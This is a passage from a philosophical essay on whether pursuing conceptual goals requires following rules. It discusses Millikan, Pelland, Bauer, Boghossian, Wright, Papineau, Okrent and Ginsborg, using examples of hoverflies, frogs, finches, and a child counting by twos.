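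Millikan answers that only one of these rules helps to explain why there are hoverflies with this mechanism. Males with the mechanism left descendants because they intercepted females, and the exception about the valley adds nothing to that explanation. The mechanism's purpose is therefore to intercept females, and a male who turned away from a female in the valley would be failing to do what he should. This purpose is definite even though no hoverfly could express it.

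Millikan's argument is stronger than the similar-looking appeal to simplicity that Kripke rejected, because it rests on what caused the mechanism to spread. The sceptic could still say that whenever a male succeeded, the female was also a female-outside-the-valley. Millikan then has to hold that being female contributed causally to the success, while being outside the valley only accompanied it. Biologists routinely make such distinctions, and a sceptic who rejected them would be objecting to causal explanation in general.

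Pelland adds an argument that seems weaker. He says that deviant rules depend on normal ones, since nobody could construct quus without first having plus. But suppose someone starts with quus and a partner function that gives 5 when both numbers are below 57 and their sum otherwise. She could define plus by using quus when both numbers are below 57 and the partner function otherwise, so plus would look to her like the artificial construction.

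The argument matters for human rule-following because Millikan treats human intentions as biological purposes too. If I explicitly intend to add, I represent adding and let the representation guide me. If letting it guide me required a second explicit intention, that would require a third, and so on without end. Millikan thinks the series stops at an unexpressed purpose. No ancestor need have had this purpose, because animals inherit ways of learning as well as particular responses. Rats, for example, learn to avoid a food that has made them sick. A circus poodle can learn to ride a tricycle, which none of its wild ancestors did, because it inherited mechanisms that helped them learn other things.

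### Flies or small dark things

A frog snaps at small dark things that move, and in a pond many of these are flies. If someone flicks a lead pellet past it, it may snap at that too. If the eye's function is to detect flies, it has made a mistake, but if its function is to detect small dark moving things, it worked as it should and the frog was unlucky.

Millikan's argument against the quoverfly rule does not settle this, because three facts each help to explain why frogs have such eyes. The frog's ancestors survived because they responded to small dark things, because those things were flies, and because flies are food. Okasha remarks that when several links in a causal chain contribute to fitness, which of them we call the function is partly a matter of convention. An animal may even respond to something that is not a link in the chain. Some plankton move up and down in the water over the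 day, mainly in response to light, but the benefit probably comes from something that varies with the light, such as the danger from predators.

Hill and colleagues answer that the dots are markers for food, and that what the frog's response is about depends on what makes it effective. They find a similar idea in Millikan's recent work, where she says that a representation must be useful because it corresponds to what it represents. Toads raise the same problem. The biologist Jörg-Peter Ewert showed them cardboard shapes and found that they approached a rectangle if it moved in the direction of its longer side, as a worm does. Hill and colleagues think a toad that does this is making a mistake, since there is nothing to eat.

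This is a good answer if the question is how the whole animal feeds itself. But someone who asks only about the eye can still say that it was working perfectly, and it is hard to see what would show that this was the wrong question. The uncertainty doesn't matter for hunger, because a frog that swallows a fly has fed itself whichever description we choose. But if the same uncertainty affected the goal of the woman in the kitchen, there might be no fact about whether she wanted tomatoes or anything that looked and tasted like them.

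The frog also shows that the third step of the circularity argument is slightly misleading in calling basic biological goals coarse. Which things will nourish a frog is a fairly exact matter, and a chemist could find out. But metabolism determines the boundary between what nourishes and what does not, and that boundary does not separate tomatoes from red peppers.

Some animals have standards that metabolism doesn't set. A young male zebra finch learns his song from his father and practises it thousands of times. Hill and colleagues describe recordings from the birds' dopamine neurons, which also respond to rewards such as food. These neurons were more active when the young bird's attempt came closer to his father's song. His attempts can therefore be better or worse by a standard that is much finer than hunger's and doesn't depend on what he happens to sing. A bird can surely learn such a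 song without a concept of it, so the finch is a serious difficulty for anyone who thinks that all goals pursued by discrimination are too coarse to set an exact standard. But the song is a particular pattern that the young bird has heard, whereas addition also applies to numbers that nobody has ever added.

### From a sense of quantity to addition

Critics of Millikan object that a rule such as addition depends on people explicitly representing it, and that biological purposes cannot account for this. Pelland replies that we can build the intention to add from simpler capacities whose content comes from evolution. He relies on psychological research into core cognition, a small set of inborn systems for dealing with things like objects and numbers. One of them, the approximate number system, registers roughly how many things there are, less precisely as the number grows. Another tracks individual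 objects, up to about four at a time. Infants who cannot yet speak have these systems, and so do many animals.

Suppose the sceptic asks Jones why she means plus and not quus. On Pelland's account, she can say that she learned to add by counting. If the sceptic asks why she was counting and not quounting, she can say that she learned to connect number words with quantities. If he asks why these were quantities and not "quuantities", Pelland answers that here Jones isn't following a rule she set for herself. Her inborn systems make her see quantities whether she wants to or not, and the history of those systems fixes what they are for, as it does for the hoverfly.

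This might well stop the regress of intentions, but it doesn't show that Jones ends up with addition. The first inborn system cannot reliably tell 125 things from 126, and the second cannot deal with more than about four. A function that gave one more than the sum whenever the sum was above 100 would fit both systems as well as addition does. The exactness has to come from what Jones learns in addition to them, especially the practice of going on to the next number word each time she counts one more thing. But "go on to the next number" is the same kind of rule that Wittgenstein's pupil seemed to have mastered before she wrote 1004. The sceptic can still ask which rule Jones learned from this practice, and the biological purpose of her number sense doesn't settle that question.

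Pelland could appeal instead to the purpose of the learning mechanisms, which may be to pick up whatever regularity the teacher's examples really have. That purpose would cover a very wide range of cases, and evolution may have given us something like it. But Pelland would still have to say what makes addition the regularity in the examples, since they also fit quus. Pelland acknowledges that researchers have not yet worked out how children get from the inborn systems to exact numbers.

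He also acknowledges a gap between rules that people express and rules that nobody expresses. People say that a child understands the rules of a game, but outside philosophy hardly anyone says that a heart follows a rule. To close it, he suggests that both kinds of rule involve expectations of how the world is supposed to behave. Infants look longer at apparently impossible events, and someone who has learned to add is surprised by the answer 5 to 57 + 68. But an expectation is not yet a standard for one's own answers, as the surprising taste of the red pepper showed. Pelland himself says that the infants do not know that a rule has been broken.

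### Standards that may not be there

William James thought that biologists deceived themselves when they treated survival as "a sort of actual should-be". He wrote in 1890 that bodies are indifferent to whether they survive, and that an onlooker supplies the idea that they ought to. Martin Kusch objects to Millikan on similar grounds. He says that a literal norm needs someone who introduces it and penalises departures from it, and that evolution provides no such person.

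Pelland replies that Kusch has assumed that norms need authorities. If they do, we can ask what sets the standard for the authority's own decisions, and appealing to a second authority only postpones the question. This reply is effective against Kusch, but it doesn't remove James's doubt. James wants a reason to say that an animal that dies has failed at something while a marble that stops short of the bottom of the bowl has not, and he doesn't require that reason to involve an authority.

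Bauer (2007), in *Normativity without Artifice*, tries to supply one. He thinks a pattern is a norm only if something corrects departures from it because they are departures. Larry pulls up any daffodil that grows out of line and leaves the others alone, so his garden has a standard, even if he has never noticed that he does this. Some patterns look normative but fail the test. There may be few old cars in Seattle because the rain rusts them, but the rain falls on new cars too, so it is not a response to departures from the pattern. The wind may blow an ant back on course after it misses its usual turn, and a falling leaf may do so another time, but nothing reliably corrects it. A man may still lay his coat over puddles for women to cross, even though no one would criticise him any more for not doing it.

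The man with the coat is a problem for the selected-effect account. If selection once favoured a trait but no longer acts on it, only the trait's history remains, and by Bauer's test the norm has lapsed. Bauer's discussion of shrimp counts against a simple version of the self-maintenance account. Many shrimp pick up scents with fine hairs on their antennae, which dirt and microbes would ruin within a couple of weeks if the shrimp didn't keep wiping them clean. Shrimp in clean water wipe their antennae just as often, so dirt doesn't prompt the wiping, even though it looks like a shrimp correcting a fault. The individual shrimp is insensitive to whether its antennae are working.

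Hunger meets this test much better, because a shortage of food prompts eating and a full stomach ends it. The pain that makes a dog rest an injured paw also meets it well. Bauer then argues that there is a norm for the shrimps' antennae after all, but one that applies to the lineage, since shrimp that cannot smell properly leave fewer offspring. But this only makes such shrimp rarer, without correcting any individual shrimp.

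Bauer's test would also undermine the first step of the circularity argument, which ties correction to a goal. On this test, Larry's habit of pulling up stray daffodils creates the standard, even if he never had rows in mind. If this is right, correction can come before any goal. But Larry's weeding so far fits both "Daffodils are to be in rows" and "Daffodils are to be in rows until next spring". To choose between them, Bauer would have to look at what Larry is disposed to do next spring, and an account that relies on his dispositions will face the objection from finitude again.

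Okasha goes further and questions whether goal-directedness is a real feature of nature at all. Writers have called a tadpole growing into a frog, a salmon swimming home and a person writing an article "goal-directed", though these have very different explanations. Psychologists have found that from an early age people see purpose where there is none. Behaviour alone also never settles what the goal is. Portia spiders, for example, seem to plan their detours to reach prey, but experiments suggest that they steer by a simple rule about horizontal lines in view. Okasha concludes that a realist's best hope is to find that goal-directed processes all involve an internal state that represents the goal and helps to bring it about.

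If nothing but such a state could make a goal real, an organism would have to represent a basic biological goal in order to have it, and being the kind of living thing it is would not be enough. Hunger would still not become a conceptual goal, because Okasha has in mind states of parts of an organism, which need not be conscious or available for thought. But some of what we call basic biological goals would be only functions. The argument about circularity could still hold, since at this point it requires only a standard that the organism does not have to grasp. Okasha notes that biologists use the notion of function constantly, and his doubts about goals do not apply to it.

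### Whether these standards are rules

The claim that basic biological goals are free of rules needs qualifying. "Intercept females" is a rule on Reiland's broad definition, and the male hoverfly conforms to it. Whether the fly follows it depends on what kind of guidance rule-following requires. Pelland says the fly does follow it, because internal states it isn't aware of guide its flight. On Boghossian's view it doesn't, because it hasn't accepted anything that could justify what it does. On Sellars's view, the answer depends on what the animal is sensitive to. A male that chases a pebble is sensitive to the marker and not to the female, but a roundworm that learns to avoid a harmful smell is at least partly sensitive to what it needs.

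Basic biological goals do involve standards, then, but it is safe to say that an organism can have such a goal without grasping a rule. This gives a naturalist a starting point. Unlike two pendulum clocks falling into step, a hungry animal can go wrong, and it can sometimes do better next time. But its body's needs determine whether it has failed, however it classified what it ate. The finch at least works towards a standard that his metabolism does not set. Even so, he need not be able to treat one of his attempts as a mistake, whereas a person trying to give the right sum can.

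## Whether applying a concept requires following a rule

A person who wants a tomato has to classify things as tomatoes, and according to the fourth step of the circularity argument, this already depends on a rule. The step is true if nobody can apply a concept without following a rule. But philosophers who defend this claim mean different things by it, and some versions are too weak to support the step.

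### Correctness, norms and guidance

The weakest claim is that classifications can be correct or incorrect, as when the woman in the kitchen mistakes the persimmon for a tomato. Most philosophers accept normativity in this weak sense for words, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Charles Travis as a dissenter. A stronger claim is that a norm governs the classification, so that she ought not to judge that the persimmon is a tomato. The strongest claim is that her grasp of such a norm guides her when she judges.

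The claim about norms is easy to confuse with the claim about guidance. Boghossian (2012) separates them with two examples in *Blind Rule-Following*. Nora has a hunch at the roulette table that the next number will be 36, and she bets all her money on it. Peter throws away an envelope from a charity without opening it. Neither has a policy of doing such things. We can still criticise Nora for believing something without evidence and Peter for not considering the appeal, so some norms apply to what they did, but neither was following a rule. Similarly, a norm against judging persimmons to be tomatoes could exist without ever guiding anyone's judgement.

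Boghossian thinks a rule guides a person only if it is her reason for what she does. Suppose a woman answers an email as soon as it arrives. If a scientist has programmed her brain to do this, she isn't following a rule of answering at once, though her brain may be. She follows the rule only if she has accepted it and her acceptance both explains her reply and makes it reasonable from her point of view. Her acceptance need not justify the reply, because people can follow bad rules, as gamblers do when they bet on black after a long run of reds. A calculator also contains a rule that explains its answers, but it has no reasons for them. Boghossian allows that it follows the rule for addition in the weaker sense in which someone's brain might follow a rule.

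### Concepts as rules and rules for using concepts

Hannah Ginsborg divides philosophers who think that concepts are normative into two groups. Kant and, on her reading, Kripke identify concepts with rules. Boghossian, Gibbard and Brandom say only that rules govern the use of concepts. Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss draw a similar distinction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia adopts, between norms that give words their meanings and norms that result from words having meanings. If a norm results from having a concept, following the norm cannot be a condition of having the concept, just as paying tax on a car is not a condition of owning it.

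So only the view that concepts are rules directly supports the fourth step. If the concept of a tomato is a rule, then a person who has the concept grasps a rule, and presumably acts on her grasp of that rule when she applies the concept. Hommen holds a view of this kind. So does Castellano (2018), who holds in *Concepts* that concepts are rules for sorting things and drawing inferences. Castellano follows Ginsborg in this, but he doesn't require the thinker to be aware, in words, of anything as correct or appropriate, and he explains the normativity of concepts by dispositions instead. This makes it easier for animals to have concepts, but he then has to answer Kripke's objections to dispositional accounts.

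Ginsborg points out a difficulty for the whole group. Suppose the rule for tomatoes is to count something as a tomato if it is a juicy red fruit of a certain shape. Nobody could grasp this rule without the concepts of juice, redness, fruit and shape. If those concepts are also rules, grasping them requires further concepts, and a child could never acquire her first concept. Ginsborg answers that a person can be aware of her response as appropriate before she grasps any rule that makes it so.

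Gibbard's argument concerns the rules that govern the use of concepts. It seems to be part of having the concept of negation that one ought not to accept both that it was snowing at some time and place and that it wasn't snowing then and there. Similarly, someone who accepts that snow is white and is considering whether something is white ought to accept that something is. Boghossian (2003), in *The Normativity of Content*, raises several objections. One is that many philosophers who explain concepts by their role in reasoning describe this role in terms of what people are disposed to infer, not what they ought to infer. Another is that the account works better for "not" and "something" than for natural kinds, because there are very few truths that a person must accept to have the concept of a tiger. Likewise, someone can believe that tomatoes are poisonous and grow underground, and still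 be thinking about tomatoes.

In the same paper Boghossian started from belief instead. His example, taken from Gibbard, is the belief that George Mallory reached the summit of Everest. If Mallory did reach it, the belief is correct, but it doesn't follow that everyone ought to have it, because there are far more truths than anyone could believe and nobody can be obliged to do the impossible. Boghossian thought it does follow that one ought to believe it only if it is true, and that nobody who failed to see this would understand what a belief is.

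But Boghossian then asked whether this norm belongs to the content of the belief or to believing. It seems more likely to belong to believing. A person can also hope or imagine that Mallory reached the summit, and she does nothing wrong if he never got there. She uses the same concepts in hoping as in believing, so if the norm came from the concepts, it should apply to the hope as well. In his later essay on Kripke, Boghossian no longer derives an "ought" from correctness.

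### Parrots and chess players

Another argument that concepts need rules starts from creatures that sort things well but seem to lack concepts. Sellars thought that a creature's behaviour can fit a pattern non-accidentally even if the creature doesn't intend to follow a rule. The movements of a bee's dance fit together because dances of this form lead other bees to nectar, and bees that danced this way left more descendants. No bee has to have the whole dance in mind. Training can produce something similar in a child. As Mark Okrent explains the idea of Sellars's followers in *Teleology, Intentionality and Acting for Reasons*, a teacher who can state a rule trains a child to act in accordance with it, and the child then does so because of that rule, although she cannot state it herself.

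For Sellars, a trained response of this kind counts as using a concept only within a larger system in which people also infer claims from other claims and act on them. Brandom gives the example of a parrot that says "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may recognise red things as reliably as a person does, but it doesn't know that red things are coloured and not green, or what would count for or against what it says. A speaker who calls a traffic light red commits herself to its being coloured and not green, and other people can ask her to defend those claims.

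The parrot example shows that a creature can discriminate red things without having the concept of red. But the parrot might lack something less than a rule. Suppose a monkey that sees a red fruit expects it to be sweet, and after biting into a sour one looks more closely at the next. The monkey has connected one response to another in a way that the parrot has not, but the description doesn't imply that it has accepted a rule about red fruit. Brandom would reply that such connections can't settle which concept a creature has, because people draw bad inferences as well as good ones. Someone who concludes that a red chilli must be sweet has made a mistake about chillies and has not changed her concept of red. This is a fair point, but it repeats the objection from error and supports only the claim that some inferences are correct and others incorrect.

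John Haugeland held that people can think about things such as bishops or electrons only if they are committed to getting things right and prepared to insist on the standards for being a bishop or an electron. A chess player who finds both her bishops on white squares concludes that somebody has moved one of them illegally or knocked the board, and she insists on putting it right. If players tolerated any arrangement of the pieces, there would soon be no game of chess and nothing on the board that counted as a bishop. Scientists likewise refuse to accept an impossible reading. They check the instrument, then the method, and may eventually give up the theory.

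This explains something that Pettit's red flag left out. The woman who bites into a pepper is surprised, but her surprise becomes evidence of a mistake for her only if she is unwilling to let it pass. However, Haugeland's requirement seems too strong as a condition on every use of a concept. A shopper who doesn't care what is in her bag has still misclassified the peppers she took for tomatoes. And if Haugeland is right, the circularity argument becomes harder to answer, because a commitment to classifying tomatoes correctly is itself a conceptual goal. The commitment and the concept would each require the other. They could perhaps develop together, but then neither would explain the other.

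### Whether an "ought" comes with correctness

Glüer and Wikforss deny that any "ought" follows from the fact that a judgement is correct. On their view, calling a judgement correct may only classify it as true, and we can classify things without prescribing anything. Hattiangadi also distinguishes between meeting a standard and doing what one ought. For instance, a child who is too short for a fairground ride doesn't meet its minimum height, but she hasn't done anything she ought not to have done.

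People say that someone ought to have known better than to take a persimmon for a tomato, so critics have to explain where this "ought" comes from. In the symposium *Normativity and Judgement* (Papineau and Tanney 1999), David Papineau traces it to the value of truth. If a person wants the truth about something, or if it is morally important that she have it, she ought to judge in ways that lead to it. He compares this to tuning a car, which someone ought to do if she wants it to go fast. Nobody concludes from this that speed is a normative notion, and Papineau thinks that truth isn't one either.

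Papineau supports this with examples of people who have reason to avoid the truth. An elderly man suspects that learning how likely he is to get cancer would upset him, so he arranges never to come across the evidence. A young man has read that people with an inflated opinion of themselves are happier and more successful, so he looks for evidence that will give him one. If a norm of truth came with every belief, each man would be doing something wrong, even if he had a stronger reason to do it. Papineau doesn't think they are doing anything wrong at all.

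An opponent can insist that both men violate a special norm of judgement, different from any moral or practical one. Papineau admits that his examples can't refute this, but he asks where such norms would come from and why anyone should care about them. He argues that they can't come from what people are disposed to judge, because individuals and whole communities can be wrong, and that calling them primitive, as McDowell does, leaves their force unexplained. Papineau's examples are also limited. Both men control what evidence they see, but neither looks at the evidence and then believes the opposite. Papineau doubts that anyone could do that deliberately. So perhaps a person can't recognise that something is a persimmon and still believe that it is a tomato, but this might be a fact about belief rather than an obligation.

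Papineau's argument depends on explaining the content of beliefs without appealing to norms. Like Millikan, he favours explaining it by biological purposes, but he doesn't think these purposes imply anything about what we ought to do. Human knuckles may have evolved for hitting people, but it doesn't follow that we ought to hit people with them. Such a purpose can at most make a response correct or incorrect.

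If Papineau is right, the "ought" in the woman's case is the ordinary one that applies to anybody with a goal. This "ought" presupposes that she wants a tomato, or wants the truth about what is on the counter, so she can't need the "ought" in order to have either goal.

### Believing and classifying without language

Young children and many animals also seem to have beliefs, though they don't seem to observe any norms of judgement. Someone who thinks that beliefs depend on such norms has to say either that a dog observes them or that it has no beliefs. According to Papineau, McDowell says that it has no beliefs. Papineau finds both options implausible. He thinks that a creature can't aim at true beliefs without the notion of a true belief, which babies and probably all animals lack. Even adults, he says, normally reason badly. They use quick methods that probably served our ancestors adequately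 but often mislead us now, though they can choose more reliable methods when it matters. Pettit too, as Boghossian notes, assumes that a creature may have beliefs without following any rules when he poses the problem of rule-following.

Having beliefs may not be enough for having concepts, but some philosophers set a standard for concepts that doesn't require language. Elisabeth Camp thinks that a creature has concepts if it can recombine its ways of representing things and use them when the things are not in front of it. An animal that could think of fruit by the river and of a leopard in the tree could then also think of a leopard by the river, even if it had never seen one there. Hans-Johann Glock holds that a creature with concepts has to classify things and not merely react to them differently, but he does not think this takes words. If a pigeon pecks at pictures of trees because it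 gets food for doing so, that wouldn't show that it meets either standard.

Camp and Glock can be read as talking about something simpler than what Brandom's followers call a concept, so the disagreement is partly about the word "concept". But the circularity argument depends on whether a creature with this simpler capacity could pursue a conceptual goal, and it seems that it could. If a monkey can think about figs when there are none around, set out to find some and reject the wrong fruit on the way, it is pursuing its goal by classifying things. Camp's standard does not require the monkey to have accepted a rule about what counts as a fig. We still need to know, though, what makes its goal figs rather than anything that looks and tastes like them.

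### Castling, email and pain

Adult speakers follow many rules, but an argument by Wright (2012), in *Replies Part I*, and Boghossian makes it very hard to believe that they follow one every time they apply a concept. Wright's example is the chess rule that a player may castle if, among other things, neither her king nor the rook has moved and the squares between them are empty. To follow the rule, she has to recognise that these conditions hold and then conclude that she may castle. If both steps always involve following a further rule, she can never start.

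Boghossian concentrates on the conclusion. A natural view, which *What Is It to Follow a Rule?* calls intuitive and plausible, is that people follow a rule by intending to act in accordance with it and then acting on this intention. Suppose someone intends to answer every email as soon as she receives it. An email arrives, she recognises it as one, and she concludes that she should answer it. But in drawing this conclusion she seems to follow another rule, which permits her to go from "If C, do A" and "C" to "Do A". If following that rule also consists in having a general intention and working out what it requires here, she has to draw another conclusion first, and another before that one. Boghossian describes the trouble as a conflict between five claims that all seem true:

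1. People can follow rules.
2. To follow a rule is to act on one's acceptance of it.
3. To accept a rule is to be in a mental state with a general content, such as an intention.
4. To act on such a state in a particular case, one has to infer what it requires in that case.
5. To make an inference is to follow a rule.

Boghossian's argument resembles one that Lewis Carroll published in 1895, in which a tortoise keeps asking Achilles for another premise before it will accept a conclusion. Carroll's argument raises a problem about what justifies good inferences, but Boghossian's also applies to bad ones, because it concerns how anyone can follow a rule of inference at all.

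We can't very well deny that people follow rules, because we reached this point by making deductions. Boghossian first considers dropping the claim that accepting a rule is a mental state with a general content. Acceptance might then be a disposition, which needs no inference to operate. But this brings back the objections from error and finitude. He adds that a person's acceptance of a rule is supposed to explain why she is disposed to act as she does, and it couldn't explain this if it were that same disposition. It doesn't help either to say that her brain makes the inferences without her knowing. If her brain represents the rule, it too has to infer what the rule requires, and if it doesn't, her acceptance is again just a disposition.

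At the end of his paper, Boghossian tentatively suggests that a general rule might be a person's reason for doing something without any inference in between. Alexander Miller defended a view of this kind in 2015. When Wittgenstein wrote that he obeys a rule blindly, he may have meant only that he applies it without interpreting it or inferring anything from it, not that he had no thought of it. If so, the woman can intend to answer her emails at once, see that one has arrived and answer it. She has accepted a rule and acted on it without making a further inference, so the regress never starts.

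Wright finds it too hard to believe that a person could follow a general rule without in some way working out what it requires in each case. He thinks it more plausible to deny that inference is always a kind of rule-following. This does not seem much easier to accept, since someone who makes an inference also seems to do something she would do in other cases of the same form. Which of them is right matters little for the present question, because either change would stop the regress of conclusions, but neither would explain how the woman recognised the email.

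Wright calls this the minor premise problem. A player who wants to castle has to judge that her king has not moved. If she could make a judgement only by following a rule, she would first have to judge that the conditions for that rule held. The problem is clearest with simple concepts. Suppose people use the word "pain" by following the rule "If in pain, assent to 'I am in pain'." They could follow it only if they could already tell that they were in pain. Nobody could learn what a tomato is from the rule "If it is a tomato, judge that it is a tomato", and a rule about juicy red fruit would still require the learner to recognise what is red. However many rules we add, a person has to make some classification without first following a rule of this form.

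Wright concludes that either basic competence in a language isn't a matter of following rules, or following a rule isn't always like castling in chess. Glüer and Wikforss reach a similar difficulty by considering motives. If a rule guides someone in forming a belief, she presumably wants to comply with the rule and believes that forming this belief would do so. If a rule must also guide her in forming that second belief, she needs a third, and so on without end.

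A defender of rules can take Wright's second option. On Reiland's broad definition, the property of being a tomato is already a rule if someone uses it to sort fruit, and this rule isn't conditional. A person who follows it doesn't have to recognise that a condition holds before she judges that the thing is a tomato, because recognising it as a tomato is how she follows the rule. This extends Miller's reply from inferences to classifications. It avoids the regress, but it doesn't clearly distinguish someone who follows the rule from a pigeon that pecks at the right door. The defender could say that the person, unlike the pigeon, would treat some of her own responses as mistakes. But that would use correction to explain guidance, and the fourth step of the circularity argument requires guidance to come before correction.

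Boghossian also thinks that the case for rules is much stronger for words than for thoughts. When someone calls a newly discovered animal a tiger, it is natural to say that her understanding of the word guides her. But if she thinks with symbols in her brain, she has no access to them and may not even know that they exist, so she can't follow rules for their use in the sense of having a rule as her reason. He argues that requiring her to do so would be circular, because she would need intentions to follow the rules and meaningful symbols to have intentions, but the symbols would have no meaning until she followed the rules. Thoughts must therefore get at least some of their content in another way.

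### Wanting a tomato

Okrent contrasts two traditions about what it is to act for a reason. In the tradition he traces to Kant, an agent acts for a reason only if she acknowledges a principle and acts because of it. Later Kantians such as Brandom argue that a creature can acknowledge a principle only if it can put it into words, and that desires get their content from their role in explaining what an agent does for reasons. They conclude that a lion, strictly speaking, doesn't want to catch a buffalo. In the Aristotelian tradition, an agent has a reason to do whatever would help it achieve its goal. A hungry lion that sees a buffalo upwind crouches in the grass because crouching helps her hide, and she hides because hiding helps her catch the buffalo. She doesn't have to recognise that she has a reason.

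Okrent argues that the Kantian kind of reason depends on the Aristotelian kind. An agent can't acknowledge a principle each time she applies one, so there must be another way of acting for a reason. Brandom answers that members of a group can treat each other's actions as correct or incorrect, by rewarding and punishing them, before any of them can state a rule. Okrent objects that we can't define reward and punishment as whatever makes behaviour more or less frequent. If we did, everything people did after their training would result from it and so accord with the rule it had established, which means nobody could ever break a rule. To reward someone is to give her something she wants or needs, so rewards can exist only if there are already creatures with goals.

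This is a good argument that rules depend on goals, but it doesn't show that they depend only on goals that involve no concepts. Okrent's assessors can try to punish someone and fail because they are wrong about what she wants. To do that, they have to classify what she did as something to punish, and perhaps also have beliefs about her desires. The goals they need are much more complicated than a hungry lion's.

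If a lion can want meat without acknowledging a principle, perhaps wanting a tomato takes nothing more than being in a state that a tomato would satisfy. Whether that is enough depends on what "satisfy" means. Bertrand Russell thought that a creature desires whatever would end its restless behaviour. Wittgenstein objected that if a man wanted an apple and a punch in the stomach took away his appetite, it would follow that he had wanted the punch. Bread might likewise end the woman's search for a tomato. A tomato satisfies her desire in a different sense, because it is what she wanted, and a desire can be satisfied in this sense only if it is already for one thing and not another.

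A desire of this sort involves correctness only in the weak sense. No norm requires her to want a tomato only if there are tomatoes, though there might be a norm to believe only what is true. And wanting to eat a tomato doesn't mean that she ought to. She has to classify things to pursue her goal, and classify them correctly to achieve it, but we have found no good reason to think she must first have accepted a rule.

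She does need to be ready to count eating the wrong thing as a mistake, and the lion may not. Okrent says that a lion can want to eat something as meat without wanting to eat it as poison, even if the meat is poisoned, and he ties such desires to what the animal needs to live. But the woman's bodily needs can't make a red pepper the wrong thing for her to have eaten. The obvious sign that it was the wrong thing is that, on learning what it was, she would say that she hadn't had a tomato yet. A more primitive form of this readiness might not require words. Okrent distinguishes simple agents such as wasps from agents with beliefs and desires partly by the ability to respond to mistaken actions as mistakes, and he doesn't require a creature to acknowledge a rule to have this ability.

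The fourth step of the circularity argument is therefore true only if "rule" has Reiland's broad sense. In the demanding sense, a person follows a rule only if she accepts it and acts on it as her reason. Some conceptual goals probably come before rules of this kind, and correction might help to explain how people came to follow them. But to count anything the woman does in pursuit of a tomato as a correction, we have to assume that she was after tomatoes, and her corrections fit a desire for tomappers just as well.

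## Explanations of how rule-following could begin

If a creature can want tomatoes without having accepted a rule about them, an explanation of rule-following can start with creatures that have no rules. The explanation must still cover what these creatures want at first and when they become able to get something wrong. It also can't assume they have a conceptual goal, such as getting a sum right, without accounting for where that goal came from. Philosophers have proposed several such explanations, which differ most on how far one learner could get alone.

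### A child who counts by twos

Imagine a child who has learned to recite 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on by copying other people. She gets to 40 and carries on to 42, although she doesn't remember hearing this part of the series. If we ask whether she should have said 43, she is puzzled and insists that 42 comes next, but she can't say why. She doesn't know what 40 plus 2 is, or what the step from 40 to 42 has in common with the step from 38 to 40.

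Ginsborg (2011), in *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules*, accepts what this child says. The child thinks that 42 is the appropriate thing to say after the numbers she has already said, without having grasped a rule that makes it appropriate. Ginsborg calls this kind of appropriateness primitive normativity. It also applies outside arithmetic. A child putting green things in a box may feel that a green spoon belongs with them before she has the concept of green.

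Ginsborg compares the child with a parrot that has learned to say "green" when it sees something green. Training explains why the parrot says "green" and not "grün". But if everything it saw in training was opaque as well as green, training doesn't explain why it goes on to say "green" when it sees a translucent green cup. To do that, the parrot needs an inborn tendency to go on from its training in one way and not another, and so does the child. Ginsborg thinks this tendency fully explains why the child says 42. The child also has a sense that 42 is appropriate, which the parrot lacks. This sense depends on the tendency, so a child who was naturally inclined to say 43 would have found 43 appropriate.

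Ginsborg admits that she can't rule out that the child merely looks forward to an adult's approval, or that the child has grasped the rule but can't put it into words. She prefers her own description mainly because it helps her answer Kripke, but she also has an argument about learning. If the child had to grasp "add 2" before she could count by twos, counting by twos couldn't be how she came to grasp it. And if practice gave her only what the parrot has, it is hard to see how it would bring her any closer to the rule. A child who feels that the green things belong together is at least on the way to seeing what they have in common.

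Ginsborg's account assumes very little about what the child wants. The child simply responds and finds her response fitting. Ginsborg rejects the view that the child wants to go on in the same way as before, because the child would then need a rule for going on in the same way, and the sceptic could ask what she meant by "same".

Ginsborg then uses the sense of fit to repair the dispositional account. Jones means addition if she is disposed to give sums and, each time, to take her answer to be appropriate. If she forgets to carry and says that 68 + 57 is 115, she has made a mistake, because 115 isn't the answer she is disposed to regard as appropriate. Ginsborg deliberately leaves the idea of a mistake out of the original sense of fit, since the account would otherwise assume what it is supposed to explain. A child who finds 42 fitting need not think that another child who says 43 is wrong,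 since for all she knows he is saying numbers at random.

This works well for slips, but less well for Smith, who never carries the 1 and finds 28 an appropriate answer to 19 + 19. By Ginsborg's standard he seems to mean some other function, unless we also take into account his readiness to change his mind after counting the nuts. In this paper she assumes that other replies can answer the objections from error and finitude, and concentrates on the one from normativity.

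The sense of fit is also compatible with many rules. After 40, 42 fits both "add 2" and "add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that". Ginsborg can answer that the child's dispositions distinguish between the rules, since they include what she would find fitting after 1000. But then the sense of fit doesn't help with very large numbers. If Jones has no disposition to answer a question that is too long for her to take in, she also has no disposition to find one of the answers appropriate.

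Ginsborg denies that a child who says 43 after 40 is on a par with one who says 42, even if both are equally sure of themselves. Before we do any philosophy, we all take it that 42 comes next, and she thinks the mere possibility of a conflicting intuition is no reason to give ours up. She defends this even for 2, 4, 6, 8, which appears in 637 sequences in an online encyclopedia of number sequences. One of these continues 30, 32, 126, 128, because it lists the numbers on either side of each Mersenne prime (a prime that is one less than a power of 2). We would think a child who continued this way was a genius, but Ginsborg holds that she would owe us an explanation, unlike a child who said 10.

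That is surely how it seems to us, but people in a community where everyone said 43 after 40 could say the same about 43. This problem is serious for someone trying to refute the sceptic, but it matters less for explaining how rule-following began. If nearly all members of a species have the same inclinations and find the same continuations fitting, they will agree often enough to learn from one another, whether or not their way of going on is the privileged one.

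Finding something appropriate seems to require the thought "this is appropriate", and so the concept of being appropriate. Ginsborg accepts this, but treats the concept as a special case, because grasping it doesn't seem to depend on an ability to go on from examples of how people use the word. She acknowledges that her account is only partly reductive and takes one attitude of this kind as given. The account therefore starts with a concept, though not with a conceptual goal. It also leaves out something that a corrective practice needs, since the child has no reason yet to care whether anyone says 42 or 43.

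### Gathering plants together

Pettit imagines humanoids, creatures like us except that they don't yet follow rules, and asks what would lead them to start. He sets a high standard for success. In his view, someone actively following a rule must be consciously trying to track a property, and it must be obvious to her that she may fail.

The humanoids begin with what Pettit calls sensitisation, which the pigeon shows when it pecks at triangular doors. After a few examples, the pigeon responds to triangular doors whatever their colour. Pettit accepts that it believes a door is triangular, and that a simple robot doing the same job would too. The humanoids can recognise food, predators and places to hide in the same way. But the pigeon can't turn its attention from the doors to triangularity. In Pettit's terms, the property is represented in the pigeon but not for it, so the pigeon can't set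 out to look for triangles.

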